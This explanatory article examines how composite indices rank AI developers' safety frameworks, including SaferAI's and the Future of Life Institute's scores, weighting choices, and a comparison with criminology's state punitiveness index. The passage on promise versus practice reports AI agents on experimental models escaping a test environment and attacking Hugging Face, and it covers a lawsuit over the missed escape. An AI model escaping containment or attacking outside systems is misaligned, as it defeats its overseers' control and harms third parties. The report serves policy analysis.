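# Composite indices of AI developers' safety frameworks and how their rankings depend on the chosen weights

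## Safety frameworks and the indices that score them

A safety framework is a document in which an AI company sets out how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Companies use different names for these documents, including "responsible scaling policy", "preparedness framework" and "frontier safety framework". The documents also differ considerably in length, vocabulary and ambition. Several organisations now score them point by point and combine the points into one number for each company, called a composite index. The resulting ranking depends partly on the documents and partly on decisions that the builder of the index made before reading them.

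### What a framework contains

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and a pilot of the first one began that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

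In most safety frameworks, the developer names in advance a capability that would make a model dangerous, tests its models for it, and commits to having stronger protection in place before further developing or deploying a model that has it. The capability is a proxy for risk. A laboratory can test whether a model helps a novice with the steps of a biological attack, but it cannot directly measure the probability that the model will contribute to one.

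A framework therefore has to say which risks it covers. The most common are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research itself. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defends this short list on the grounds that frameworks are most useful where a frontier model adds risk beyond what existing tools allow and the harm to public safety could be severe. Developers still differ in which risks they cover. Meta's framework covers cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. Google DeepMind's adds harmful manipulation, machine-learning research and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend), while Cohere's covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code.

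The next parts of a framework are the thresholds, the levels of capability or risk at which the company has to act, and the mitigations, the actions it has to take. Some mitigations protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run a copy. Others limit what users can get out of the model after release. Finally, a framework should say who judges whether a model has crossed a threshold, who can stop a release, and who checks that the company followed the procedure.

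One clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (version 2) links a risk to a capability threshold and a consequence. OpenAI undertakes to hold back any model that crosses a "High" capability threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. For biological and chemical threats, a model reaches High when it can meaningfully help someone with only a basic technical background in the field create a known threat. OpenAI measures that help against the tools available in 2021. A higher threshold, "Critical", requires safeguards during development too, whether or not the company plans to release the model. The clause does not specify how much minimising is sufficient, so a reader outside the company could not use it to predict a decision in a close case.

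Loose wording of this kind is common. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks for SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI developers manage risk. They found that most developers attach phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" to significant actions like pausing development. Counting the elements present in each framework does not capture this. METR counts nine of the twelve companies as having capability thresholds, including Meta and xAI. But Meta writes that it "will stop development" of a model that reaches its critical threshold and that it cannot make safe, whereas xAI describes thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". An index has to grade the elements to reflect that difference.

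### Why outsiders compare them

Frameworks began as voluntary documents, and three developments gave them a public role. One was a set of commitments that sixteen organisations signed at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, announced by the British and South Korean governments. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, holds the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation could keep its risks below the thresholds. The commitments are voluntary and carry no penalty for breaking them.

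Six of the original sixteen (IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai) do not appear among METR's twelve. A ranking of published frameworks leaves such companies out, so even the developer in last place has produced a document to score.

California later made the practice a legal duty through Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a "large frontier developer" to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework. The term covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics, including thresholds, mitigations,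 third-party assessment, the security of unreleased weights, internal governance, and risks from the company's own use of its models. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If a company fails to comply with its own framework, the state's Attorney General can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

The act prescribes which topics a framework must cover but mostly lets the company decide how strict its commitments are. Two frameworks of very different strictness could therefore both satisfy the law, and a developer that promises little is less likely to violate its own framework. Stelling and colleagues add that it remains legally unclear what would count as such a violation, and vague commitments make that harder to decide.

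The European Union's AI Act places obligations on providers of general-purpose AI models that pose "systemic risk", the act's term for large-scale harm. A provider can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice, which requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. The Code specifies more of the framework's content than the Californian act does. Its Measure 4.1 requires measurable risk tiers defined by what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

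SB 53 was still law in late 2026, and California was working out how to implement it, the subject of *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer and colleagues (2026). By then New York and Illinois had also enacted frontier-AI laws that deal with safety frameworks, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The federal government has tried to displace such state rules by executive order, legislative proposal and draft agency statement, but none of these is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reported at the end of November. A bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, though one of its two sponsors now wants to let more protective state laws stand.

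Now that laws refer to these documents, more people have a reason to know which are strong. Stelling and colleagues mention regulators looking for gaps, investors judging their exposure, and businesses that build on a developer's model and may inherit its liabilities. They also argue that once one company has committed to publishing detailed thresholds or hiring outside auditors, its competitors can less easily call the step impractical. This argument can be made by comparing policies on each point separately, without an overall score. An overall score is useful mainly because few people will read twelve policies and several hundred marks.

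### A composite index in miniature

SaferAI's index combines 65 criteria. The AI Safety Index combines 33 indicators and is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology. A much smaller index can show how rankings depend on the chosen weights.

Alder and Birch are two invented developers, each with a published framework. An index builder scores both from 0 to 100 on three broad dimensions: thresholds, mitigations and governance. Each dimension score comes from narrower points, called indicators. Governance has two indicators, whether a named executive can stop a release and whether outsiders audit the company's compliance. Alder scores 20 and 0 on these, an average of 10. Birch scores 60 and 30, an average of 45.

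To get from three scores to one, the builder takes a weighted mean:

C = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃, where w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 100%

Here C is the composite score, each s is the developer's score on one dimension, and each w is that dimension's weight. The builder multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results. An index with more dimensions has more terms.

| | Thresholds | Mitigations | Governance | Composite, equal weights | Composite, weights of 25%, 25% and 50% |
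|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 60 | 50 | 10 | 40 | 32.5 |
| Birch | 30 | 30 | 45 | 35 | 37.5 |

With equal weights, Alder leads by five points. A builder who thinks promises are worth little unless somebody enforces them might give governance half the total weight. Birch would then lead by five points, even though neither company's framework had changed.

Most of the argument about indices concerns weights, perhaps because they are printed as numbers and anyone can propose different ones. The builder also made four other choices, including which dimensions and indicators to use. If the index left out mitigations and weighted the other two dimensions equally, Birch would lead Alder by 37.5 to 35. If it instead kept all three dimensions and added a third governance indicator, a public log of changes to the framework, on which Alder earned 100 and Birch 0, Alder would score 40 on governance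 and Birch 30. Alder's overall lead under equal weights would then grow from 5 points to 20.

The builder also chooses the scale, and one who distrusts fine gradations might record only pass or fail. With a pass mark of 25, Birch passes on all three dimensions and Alder on two. With a pass mark of 40, Alder still passes on two, but Birch passes on only one. Lastly, the builder chooses the aggregation rule, the formula that turns several scores into one. In a weighted mean, Alder's 60 for thresholds helps offset its 10 for governance. A geometric mean (the cube root of the three scores multiplied together) is reduced more by a single very low score, and gives Alder about 31 and Birch about 34.

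The example is deliberately sensitive to the weights. Alder and Birch have similar overall scores and each is better at something, so almost any change in the weights can reverse their order. Real developers may be further apart. We can check this with SaferAI's paper, which gives scores for twelve developers on four dimensions. The scores in its March 2026 version predate Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0.

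A rank correlation measures how closely two rankings of the twelve developers agree. It is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the exact reverse of the other, and about 0 if a developer's place in one doesn't help predict its place in the other. Spearman's version uses the differences between each developer's two positions, while Kendall's compares the number of pairs of developers that the two rankings put in the same order with the number they put in opposite orders.

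### Promise, practice and model behaviour

Alder's score of 40 applies to its framework document, not to the company or the safety of its models. A company can publish a demanding framework and ignore it, or publish a short, vague one and still run its laboratory carefully. Even a company that keeps every promise it made can produce a model that behaves in ways nobody there foresaw.

An index based only on documents can at best measure a policy's strictness, meaning how much it demands and how firmly it binds. Criminologists have a similar concept for penal policy, called punitiveness, and have been trying to measure it for longer. Stelling and colleagues list among their study's weaknesses that documented commitments may not reflect what companies do.

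A case from 2026 shows that a safety framework's text can be a poor guide to the developer's practice and its models' behaviour. In July, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment, reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In November, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* mainly concerns the company's practice. Bonta alleges that OpenAI had assured the public of strict controls and constant oversight, that it missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and that it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". No court has ruled on these claims. OpenAI's spokesperson replied, in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the suit singles out one company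 over a problem every major laboratory has identified. The "internal policies" in the complaint may not be the published Preparedness Framework. But someone who had only read and scored that framework in June could not have foreseen the attack or judged whether Bonta's account of the company is fair.

Bonta sued under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. SB 53 did not cover the hack, as Pho (2026) reported in September in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

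SB 53 imposes separate duties for each of the three. A large developer must publish its framework, comply with it and make no materially false statement about its compliance, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These duties give index builders very unequal amounts of public evidence. The frameworks are on the companies' websites, but the incident reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. The annual report that the Office must produce from January 2027 will contain only anonymised and aggregated information, so it can't be used to score individual companies. The transparency reports that developers must write for each new model provide some further evidence, including summaries of their own risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

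Independent audits could narrow the gap. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, that regulate who may audit AI systems and how. Neither law requires a developer to have an audit, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* points out.

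## How the current indices of AI developers are built

SaferAI scores only what a company has written in its safety framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also covers the company's conduct and the behaviour of its models, so the framework accounts for a small part of each grade. SaferAI set fixed weights and published them, while the Future of Life Institute leaves most of the weighting to a panel of experts.

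### What SaferAI scores

SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, drew on everything a company had made public, including research papers and system cards, the reports that developers publish alongside new models. For the current index, Stelling and colleagues considered only the frameworks. They argue that a framework is a standing commitment, whereas a system card may only record what a company did once. They also wanted to avoid rewarding large companies for publishing more. Some companies lose credit as a result. Anthropic, for example, described in 2022 how it had testers attack a model in search of unforeseen dangers, but it scores 0% for looking for unknown risks because its framework doesn't commit it to doing so.

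Stelling and colleagues derived their 65 indicators, which they call criteria, from a risk-management scheme that Siméon Campos and others, including two of the same team, published in 2025. That scheme adapts practices from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. The indicators fall into four dimensions:

- Risk identification (9 indicators) covers whether the company considers the dangers known from the research literature, looks for new ones, and works out step by step how a model's capabilities could lead to harm.
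- Risk analysis and evaluation (15 indicators) covers how much risk the company is willing to accept and the thresholds it sets as a result. Thresholds should come in pairs, so that each level of danger has a matching level of protection that the company must reach.
- Risk treatment (21 indicators) covers the mitigations themselves, the evidence that they work, and the company's monitoring of its models and safeguards over time.
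- Risk governance (20 indicators) covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them, whether anyone audits the company, and what it tells the public.

Stelling and colleagues call this standard aspirational. They expected low scores, because the older industries have had decades to develop their practices and AI developers have had a few years.

Each indicator has a checklist, and a framework can score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on it. A score of 0% means that the framework doesn't mention the point, 50% that it deals with the point reasonably well but leaves important gaps, and 100% that it meets the highest possible standard. The steps are smaller near the ends because the scorers think that distinguishing a bare mention from no mention takes more precision than grading the middle of the range.

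One indicator is whether the company has described, at least in words, the most risk it will accept in each area. Meta scores 75% because it lists the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent in each area. xAI scores 50% because it gives a figure for misuse (more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack) but none for losing control of a model. Google DeepMind scores 10% because it refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining either the risk or the harm.

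A firm commitment scores higher than a hedged one, so a change of wording can lower a developer's score. In its February 2025 framework, xAI committed to having outside teams test its safeguards. The August version dropped that commitment and replaced "would" with "may". Stelling and colleagues lowered xAI's scores for outside verification, post-incident procedures and information sharing. They note that such edits may not reflect any change inside the company, and that outsiders can't tell without a published explanation.

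The scorers check whether a framework describes a process but don't judge how well the company designed it. A developer could define its capability thresholds clearly, set them too high to catch a dangerous model before release, and still score well. It could also commit to an outside audit and then hire an auditor with little expertise or independence.

Four researchers scored twelve developers on 65 indicators, for a total of 780 scores. One scored the first three dimensions, a second scored governance, and two more reviewed all the scores for consistency between companies. They published quotations from the frameworks and a written rationale for each score, so readers can check the basis for any score they disagree with. SaferAI also discloses that it helped G42, the Emirati company in third place, write its framework. Readers can check G42's scores in the same way, but SaferAI's involvement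 makes a high score less surprising.

### How SaferAI weights and combines the scores

SaferAI takes weighted means in several stages. It combines indicators into groups, groups into dimensions, and dimensions into an overall score.

Amazon's result for risk identification can be followed from the bottom up. Its framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, but leaves out dangers such as manipulation and loss of control. Amazon scores 25% for its coverage and 0% for justifying the omissions. These two indicators have equal weight, so the group scores 12.5%. Amazon also scores 10% for its search for unknown risks and about 11% for working out how harm could occur. The three groups carry 40%, 20% and 40% of the dimension:

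0.40 × 12.5 + 0.20 × 10 + 0.40 × 11 = 11.4

SaferAI reports this as 11%. Amazon's other dimension scores are 16%, 23% and 22%. Each dimension counts for a quarter of the total, so the overall score is 18%.

The weights are nested, so an indicator's share of the overall score is its own weight multiplied by the weights of the levels above it. This share is hard to see from the printed percentages.

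| Indicator | Weights multiplied together | Share of overall score |
|---|---|---|
| The framework covers the main risks in the literature | 25% × 40% × 50% | 5% |
| The company will halt development if it can't achieve the required protection | 25% × 65% × 20% | 3.25% |
| A board committee oversees decisions about risk | 25% × 20% × 50% | 2.5% |
| The company has an executive risk officer with sufficient resources | 25% × 20% × 16.7% | 0.83% |
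| Outside evaluators may report their findings without interference | 25% × 50% × 10% × 15% | 0.19% |

The first indicator in the table has the largest weight of any indicator, about 27 times that of the last, which has the smallest. A list of the right risks also counts for more than a commitment to stop when protection falls short, though a regulator might well prefer the reverse. The paper's brief explanation is that the team weighted each indicator by its own "assessment of its importance for effective risk management". That may be a reasonable judgement by people who know the subject, but it gives readers little reasoning to assess.

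The indicators have unequal weights partly because each dimension gets a quarter of the total. The 9 indicators for risk identification average 2.8% each, while the 21 for risk treatment average 1.2%. If SaferAI had split one of the risk identification indicators into two, the dimension's weight would not have changed. A plain average of all 65 indicators would instead give risk treatment almost a third of the total and risk identification about a seventh.

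SaferAI departs from the weighted mean where a developer can achieve the same aim in different ways. For both the security of model weights and safeguards against misuse, it averages a score for how precisely the developer defines its measures with a score for how well it shows that they are sufficient. If the developer scores higher than this average for having outsiders verify the measures, SaferAI uses the verification score instead. A developer that publishes few details but submits to a rigorous outside check can therefore still do well. The rule makes no difference to the published scores in either area. No developer scores above 25% for outside verification, and those that score above zero have a higher average on the other two scores.

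Three indicators have no effect on the ranking either, because all twelve developers score zero on them. They assess whether a developer commits not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, whether it states its acceptable risk as a probability multiplied by a severity, and whether it justifies accepting more risk than other industries do. Together they carry about 3.4% of the total weight, so the zeros lower the highest score that any of these frameworks could have reached.

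### SaferAI's scores for twelve developers

Stelling and colleagues give the following scores in the March 2026 version of their paper. They assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, so the scores don't cover version 3.0, in which Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally.

| Developer | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Overall |
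|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 24% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 22% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
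| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 17% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Peer ceiling | 47% | 28% | 54% | 75% | 51% |

Anthropic and OpenAI are well ahead of the rest, and eight of the twelve developers score 20% or less. No company reaches 50% on any dimension. Many of the gaps in the middle of the table are small. One point separates Meta from Google DeepMind, and Microsoft and Amazon have the same score.

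Companies with similar totals can have very different frameworks. xAI and NVIDIA both score 16%. xAI does better than most at identifying risks, partly because it publishes a five-step account of how someone might use AI to develop a biological or chemical weapon, but it comes last in risk treatment. It says only that it has "implemented appropriate information security standards" to protect its models from theft, and it lists safeguards against misuse, such as monitoring a model's output, without tying them to particular levels of capability. NVIDIA's scores are more even, and its best dimension is governance. Governance is also largely why G42 ranks third. It scores 90% for its management risk committee, the only formal one among the twelve companies.

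The paper's appendix contains a second set of totals that differ from those in the main table by about a point. Anthropic's total there, for example, is 35%. The overall order stays the same except that the two ties disappear. Scores on single dimensions differ more. In the main table OpenAI leads on risk analysis with 28% and Meta has 27%, but in the appendix Meta leads with 30% and OpenAI has 25%. G42's governance score is 38% in one place and 42% in the other. Anyone reworking the index should therefore use only one set of figures.

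The last row of the table gives the peer ceiling, the score of a hypothetical developer that copied the best existing provision on every indicator. Stelling and colleagues calculated it by taking the highest score any company achieved on each indicator and combining these scores with the usual weights. The result is 51%, nearly three times the median. They conclude that much higher scores are feasible, since some company has already published each of the provisions.

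One reason to be cautious about this conclusion is that on 24 of the 65 indicators, the highest score belongs to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues regard as leading in model capabilities (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). The paper acknowledges that companies with less capable models may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they feel less pressure to carry them out. For example, a company can easily promise to stop at a dangerous capability if it doesn't expect to get near it.

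The 28% ceiling for risk analysis also looks like a mistake. It equals OpenAI's score, even though different companies score best on different indicators in that dimension. The appendix gives ceilings of 23% and 48% for the dimension's two parts, which carry 35% and 65% of the weight, and these combine to about 39%. With that correction, the overall ceiling would be about 54%, and the gap between the ceiling and the median in risk analysis would grow from 11 points to 22. Stelling and colleagues suggest, because this gap is small, that good methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet. The corrected gap would still be the smallest of the four, but it would support that suggestion less strongly.

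SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. The March scores are still useful for studying how the index works, but not for judging the companies' current policies.

### The Future of Life Institute's panel

The Future of Life Institute published its first index in November 2024, covering six companies. The fourth edition, from July 2026, covers nine. Its staff chose companies mainly by their rank on Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models, and by whether they were still investing in frontier systems. They also wanted at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia. A company doesn't need a safety framework to be included, and the index covers Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai, which had none.

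The edition has 37 indicators in six dimensions, which the Institute calls domains. (Stelling and colleagues give the number as 33, for an earlier edition.) Four of the indicators concern safety frameworks, and the other 33 cover a much wider range of evidence:

- Risk assessment (6 indicators) covers the testing that companies have carried out on their current models, such as trials of whether a model helps people cause harm, and the access they give to outside testers.
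- Current harms (9 indicators) includes results on four sets of published safety benchmarks, the company's record of serious incidents, and military use of its models.
- Existential safety (4 indicators) covers research and planning for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.
- Governance and accountability (4 indicators) covers the company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
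- Information sharing (10 indicators) covers transparency, voluntary commitments and the company's position on AI legislation.

Some of the indicators involve contested views about what a responsible company should do. One is whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. Another is whether the company answered the Institute's own survey. A developer could publish detailed information about its models and still do badly on both.

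For each indicator, the staff compiled company documents, news reports, benchmark results and survey answers, with a cut-off date of 3 June 2026. Five companies returned the survey: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. The staff passed the evidence to seven reviewers, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger and the governance researcher Robert Trager. Each reviewer graded only the dimensions in their area of expertise. The evidence also included summaries of Chinese regulation and relevant European and American laws, so that reviewers wouldn't judge Chinese companies by American norms of voluntary disclosure.

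Each reviewer gives each company one letter grade per dimension. The letters convert to numbers on the American grade-point scale, where an A+ is 4.3, an A is 4.0 and an F is 0. The Institute sets no weights for the indicators within a dimension, so one reviewer may base most of the governance grade on whistleblower protection while another may hardly consider it. The Institute averages the reviewers' grades for each dimension and then averages the six dimension scores.

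| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance and accountability | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
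| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Some differences between companies' scores are lost in the letter grades. The Institute appears to round down, giving each company the highest grade whose threshold it has reached. OpenAI's 2.28, just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+, is listed as a C on the scorecard but as a C+ in the report's text. xAI's 0.65 is an F because a D- requires 0.7, so an F can mean any score from zero to just under 0.7. Rounding down also means that the average of each company's six letter grades is lower than its published overall score. Anthropic's letter grades, for example, average 2.55, while its published score is 2.66.

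Experts who set the weights themselves can adjust when one fact matters far more than the index's builder expected, which a fixed formula can't do. The Institute gives much the same reason, that reviewers should be free to emphasise what they consider most critical, but admits that this freedom makes it harder to keep grades consistent between reviewers. The individual grades are confidential, so an outsider can't find out which indicators drove a dimension score or test how other weights would have changed it. A reader can change any weight in SaferAI's index and recalculate the ranking, but can change only the weights of the six dimensions in the Institute's, and has to work from rounded letter grades.

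### How much a framework counts in the Institute's grade

An equal average of six dimensions gives safety frameworks one sixth of the overall grade. Raising a framework's grade by a full letter, such as from a C to a B, would add about 0.17 to a company's overall score. If Mistral, which ranks last, published a framework that earned a C, its overall score would rise by at most a third of a point, to 0.66, which is still a failing grade.

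The Institute adopted SaferAI's structure for this part of its index, so its four indicators on frameworks have the same names as SaferAI's four dimensions. SaferAI also supplied the evidence behind its own ratings, but the Institute's reviewers did all the grading. The two indices are therefore not fully independent. Both rank Anthropic's framework first and OpenAI's second, but this is weaker confirmation than it would be if the two organisations had chosen their questions and gathered their evidence separately. For third place, SaferAI puts Meta a point ahead of Google DeepMind, while the Institute's reviewers gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-.

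The reviewers also read later documents than Stelling and colleagues did, including version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic nevertheless got the highest framework grade, a B-, and reviewers credited its detailed definitions, risk tiers and outside reviews. The panel's complaints about the other leading frameworks resemble SaferAI's. The panel noted that few thresholds are quantitative and that OpenAI's leadership can overrule its safety advisory group.

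Companies without a framework can still get some credit here. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-, partly for signing safety commitments and partly for having dedicated safety teams. The Institute says their ratings largely reflect China's regulatory environment and owe little to the companies' own leadership. A company with a weak framework could therefore receive the same grade as one that has no framework but operates under stricter regulation.

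Changes in rank between editions are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Since the previous edition in December 2025, Meta has risen from sixth place to fourth and xAI has fallen from fourth to seventh. In that time the Institute added the indicators on serious incidents and military use, and Trager joined the panel. xAI also did not return the survey, for the first time since the first edition. It got an F for current harms, where reviewers criticised the use of its chatbot Grok to produce sexual images of children and to "nudify" people. Those incidents would have counted against xAI under any sensible scheme, but the published grades don't show how much of its fall came from its conduct and how much from the changes to the index.

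### Other scorecards and rubrics

AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, also looks well beyond the frameworks. It is no longer current, since Stein-Perlman last updated it in September 2025. Stelling and colleagues report that it gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while their own index gives the two companies 20% and 21%. The two scales measure different things, so the matching scores for Google DeepMind are a coincidence. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference in Meta's scores to their focus on explicit written commitments. The Future of Life Institute's index uses AI Lab Watch's record of companies' published safety research and adds newer papers and companies that Stein-Perlman didn't cover.

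The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from a research centre at Stanford University, measures transparency about AI models. The Future of Life Institute cites its October 2023 and May 2024 editions as earlier efforts in the same field. Transparency overlaps with what SaferAI measures, because raters can only score promises that companies have published, but a company could be entirely open about a policy that demands very little.

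Two proposals from 2024 set out grading criteria but didn't grade any frameworks. Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed seven broad criteria, each graded from A to F. A paper by Titus for the Federation of American Scientists listed nine, including clarity and robustness. Broad criteria like these let a grader judge the quality of a policy as well as its contents. For example, a grader can mark a framework down for a threshold that is clearly defined but far too high, which SaferAI's checklists don't allow. Stelling and colleagues object that a company can't tell from a word such as "robustness" which practices would earn a good grade. They expect frameworks that do well on their 65 indicators to do well on the broader rubrics too, but they don't test this by grading the same twelve documents both ways.

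## How criminologists measure the punitiveness of a penal policy

American states have their own criminal laws, courts and prisons, and criminologists study which states are more punitive and why. Most have measured punitiveness by a single proxy, the imprisonment rate. In *Introducing a New Measurement of State Punitiveness*, Kutateladze (2008) instead built an index of 44 variables. It covers what states do to suspects, defendants and prisoners, but not how harshly the public wants them treated.

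### Gordon's three kinds of toughness

Kutateladze names only one true forerunner, a 1989 study by Diana Gordon, who later sat on his dissertation committee. Her "Topography of Criminal Justice" examined the "get-tough" policies that states adopted in the 1970s and early 1980s. She collected 32 variables on sentencing, parole and probation, defendants' rights, investigation and trial, the number of people in custody, and the resources of the criminal justice system. She then ran a factor analysis, a method that looks for a few unobserved quantities, called factors, that could explain why the variables rise and fall together. With a single factor, the model for each variable is:

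x = λf + e

Here x is a state's score on the variable, f is its position on the factor, e is the part of the score that the factor doesn't explain, and λ is the variable's loading. If x and f are in standard units, the loading is the correlation between them, and its square is the share of the variation in x that the factor explains. Analysts can also use loadings as weights, because a variable more closely related to the factor is a better measure of it. They then don't have to decide how much each variable matters.

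Gordon found three factors:

- Custody (14 variables) had its highest loadings on the prison rate (0.88) and the jail rate (0.86). The District of Columbia, Nevada and Maryland were the toughest.
- Parole policy (5 variables) had its highest loadings on discretionary parole decisions (0.87) and sentence lengths (0.77). Indiana, Illinois and Maine were the toughest.
- Symbolic punishment (9 variables) included sentences of more than 20 years (0.70), growth in criminal justice's share of state spending (0.53) and the death penalty (0.50). Arkansas, Mississippi and Virginia were the toughest.

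Gordon listed the ten toughest jurisdictions on each of three factors. The lists contain 23 different jurisdictions, and only Alaska is on all three. She concluded that a state can be punitive in several ways.

Factor analysis leaves some judgement to the analyst, who has to name the factors. Growth in spending, for example, is not obviously a symbolic form of punishment. The method also needs many cases. Kutateladze decided against using it on 50 states, citing statisticians who think even a poor factor analysis needs at least 100 cases. The same objection applies to Gordon's study.

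### Kutateladze's 44 variables

Kutateladze sorted his variables into five groups by subject:

- Political and symbolic punishment (11 variables) covers life sentences, the death penalty, sex offender registries, the loss of voting rights, and "three strikes" laws, which impose very long sentences on repeat offenders.
- Incarceration (15 variables) covers how readily a state imprisons people and how long it keeps them.
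- Punishing "immorality" (5 variables) covers statutory rape laws and arrests for prostitution, drugs, gambling and public drunkenness.
- Conditions of confinement (7 variables) covers overcrowding, spending on prisoners, deaths, sexual violence and lawsuits against prison authorities.
- Juvenile justice (6 variables) covers the age limits of juvenile courts, the transfer of children to adult courts, and the detention of young offenders.

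He wanted as many variables as he could find data for, because he thought flaws in any one would then matter less. He also included measures of both law and practice, since states often apply their laws very differently from how they are written. Three variables cover the death penalty: what the law provides and how far the state carries it out, how often the state executes people, and how many prisoners are on death row.

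Kutateladze scores each state on each variable from 0 (minimal punitiveness) to 4 (extreme). For numerical data, he usually ranks the states and divides them into five groups of ten, so the score reflects a state's rank but not how far its figure is from those of other states. For legal provisions, he defines what each score means. On the first death penalty variable, a state scores 0 if it has abolished the penalty, 1 if it keeps the law but sentences nobody to death, 2 if it passes death sentences but doesn't carry them out, and 3 if it executes people for intentional murder. It scores 4 if it also executes people under the felony murder rule, which makes someone guilty of murder for a death that occurs during another serious crime, even if the death was accidental.

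A state with a lot of crime may have full prisons without being harsh. Kutateladze therefore divides many of his figures by the number of arrests instead of by population. The results then depend on how well the police report arrests. Kansas has the most prisoners serving life with the possibility of parole per murder arrest, but he had only one year of arrest figures for Kansas, which showed just 19 murder arrests.

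### Florida's score, step by step

In 2002, 5,118 prisoners in Florida were serving life without parole. The state's police had been making an average of 794 arrests a year for murder and non-negligent manslaughter. The ratio of these prisoners to annual arrests, 6.4, is among the ten highest, so Florida scores 4. For life sentences with parole, the ratio is 3.8, in the second-lowest quintile, so Florida scores 1. It scores 0 for other long sentences and 4 for how it applies the death penalty. Its eleven scores for political and symbolic punishment total 33, a mean of 3.00.

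Kutateladze calculates the other four group means in the same way. The overall score is the mean of the five:

(3.00 + 2.53 + 3.80 + 1.43 + 2.83) / 5 = 2.72

This is the highest score of any state. Maine has the lowest.

| Group | Number of variables | Florida | Maine | Weight of each variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political and symbolic punishment | 11 | 3.00 | 0.55 | 1.8% |
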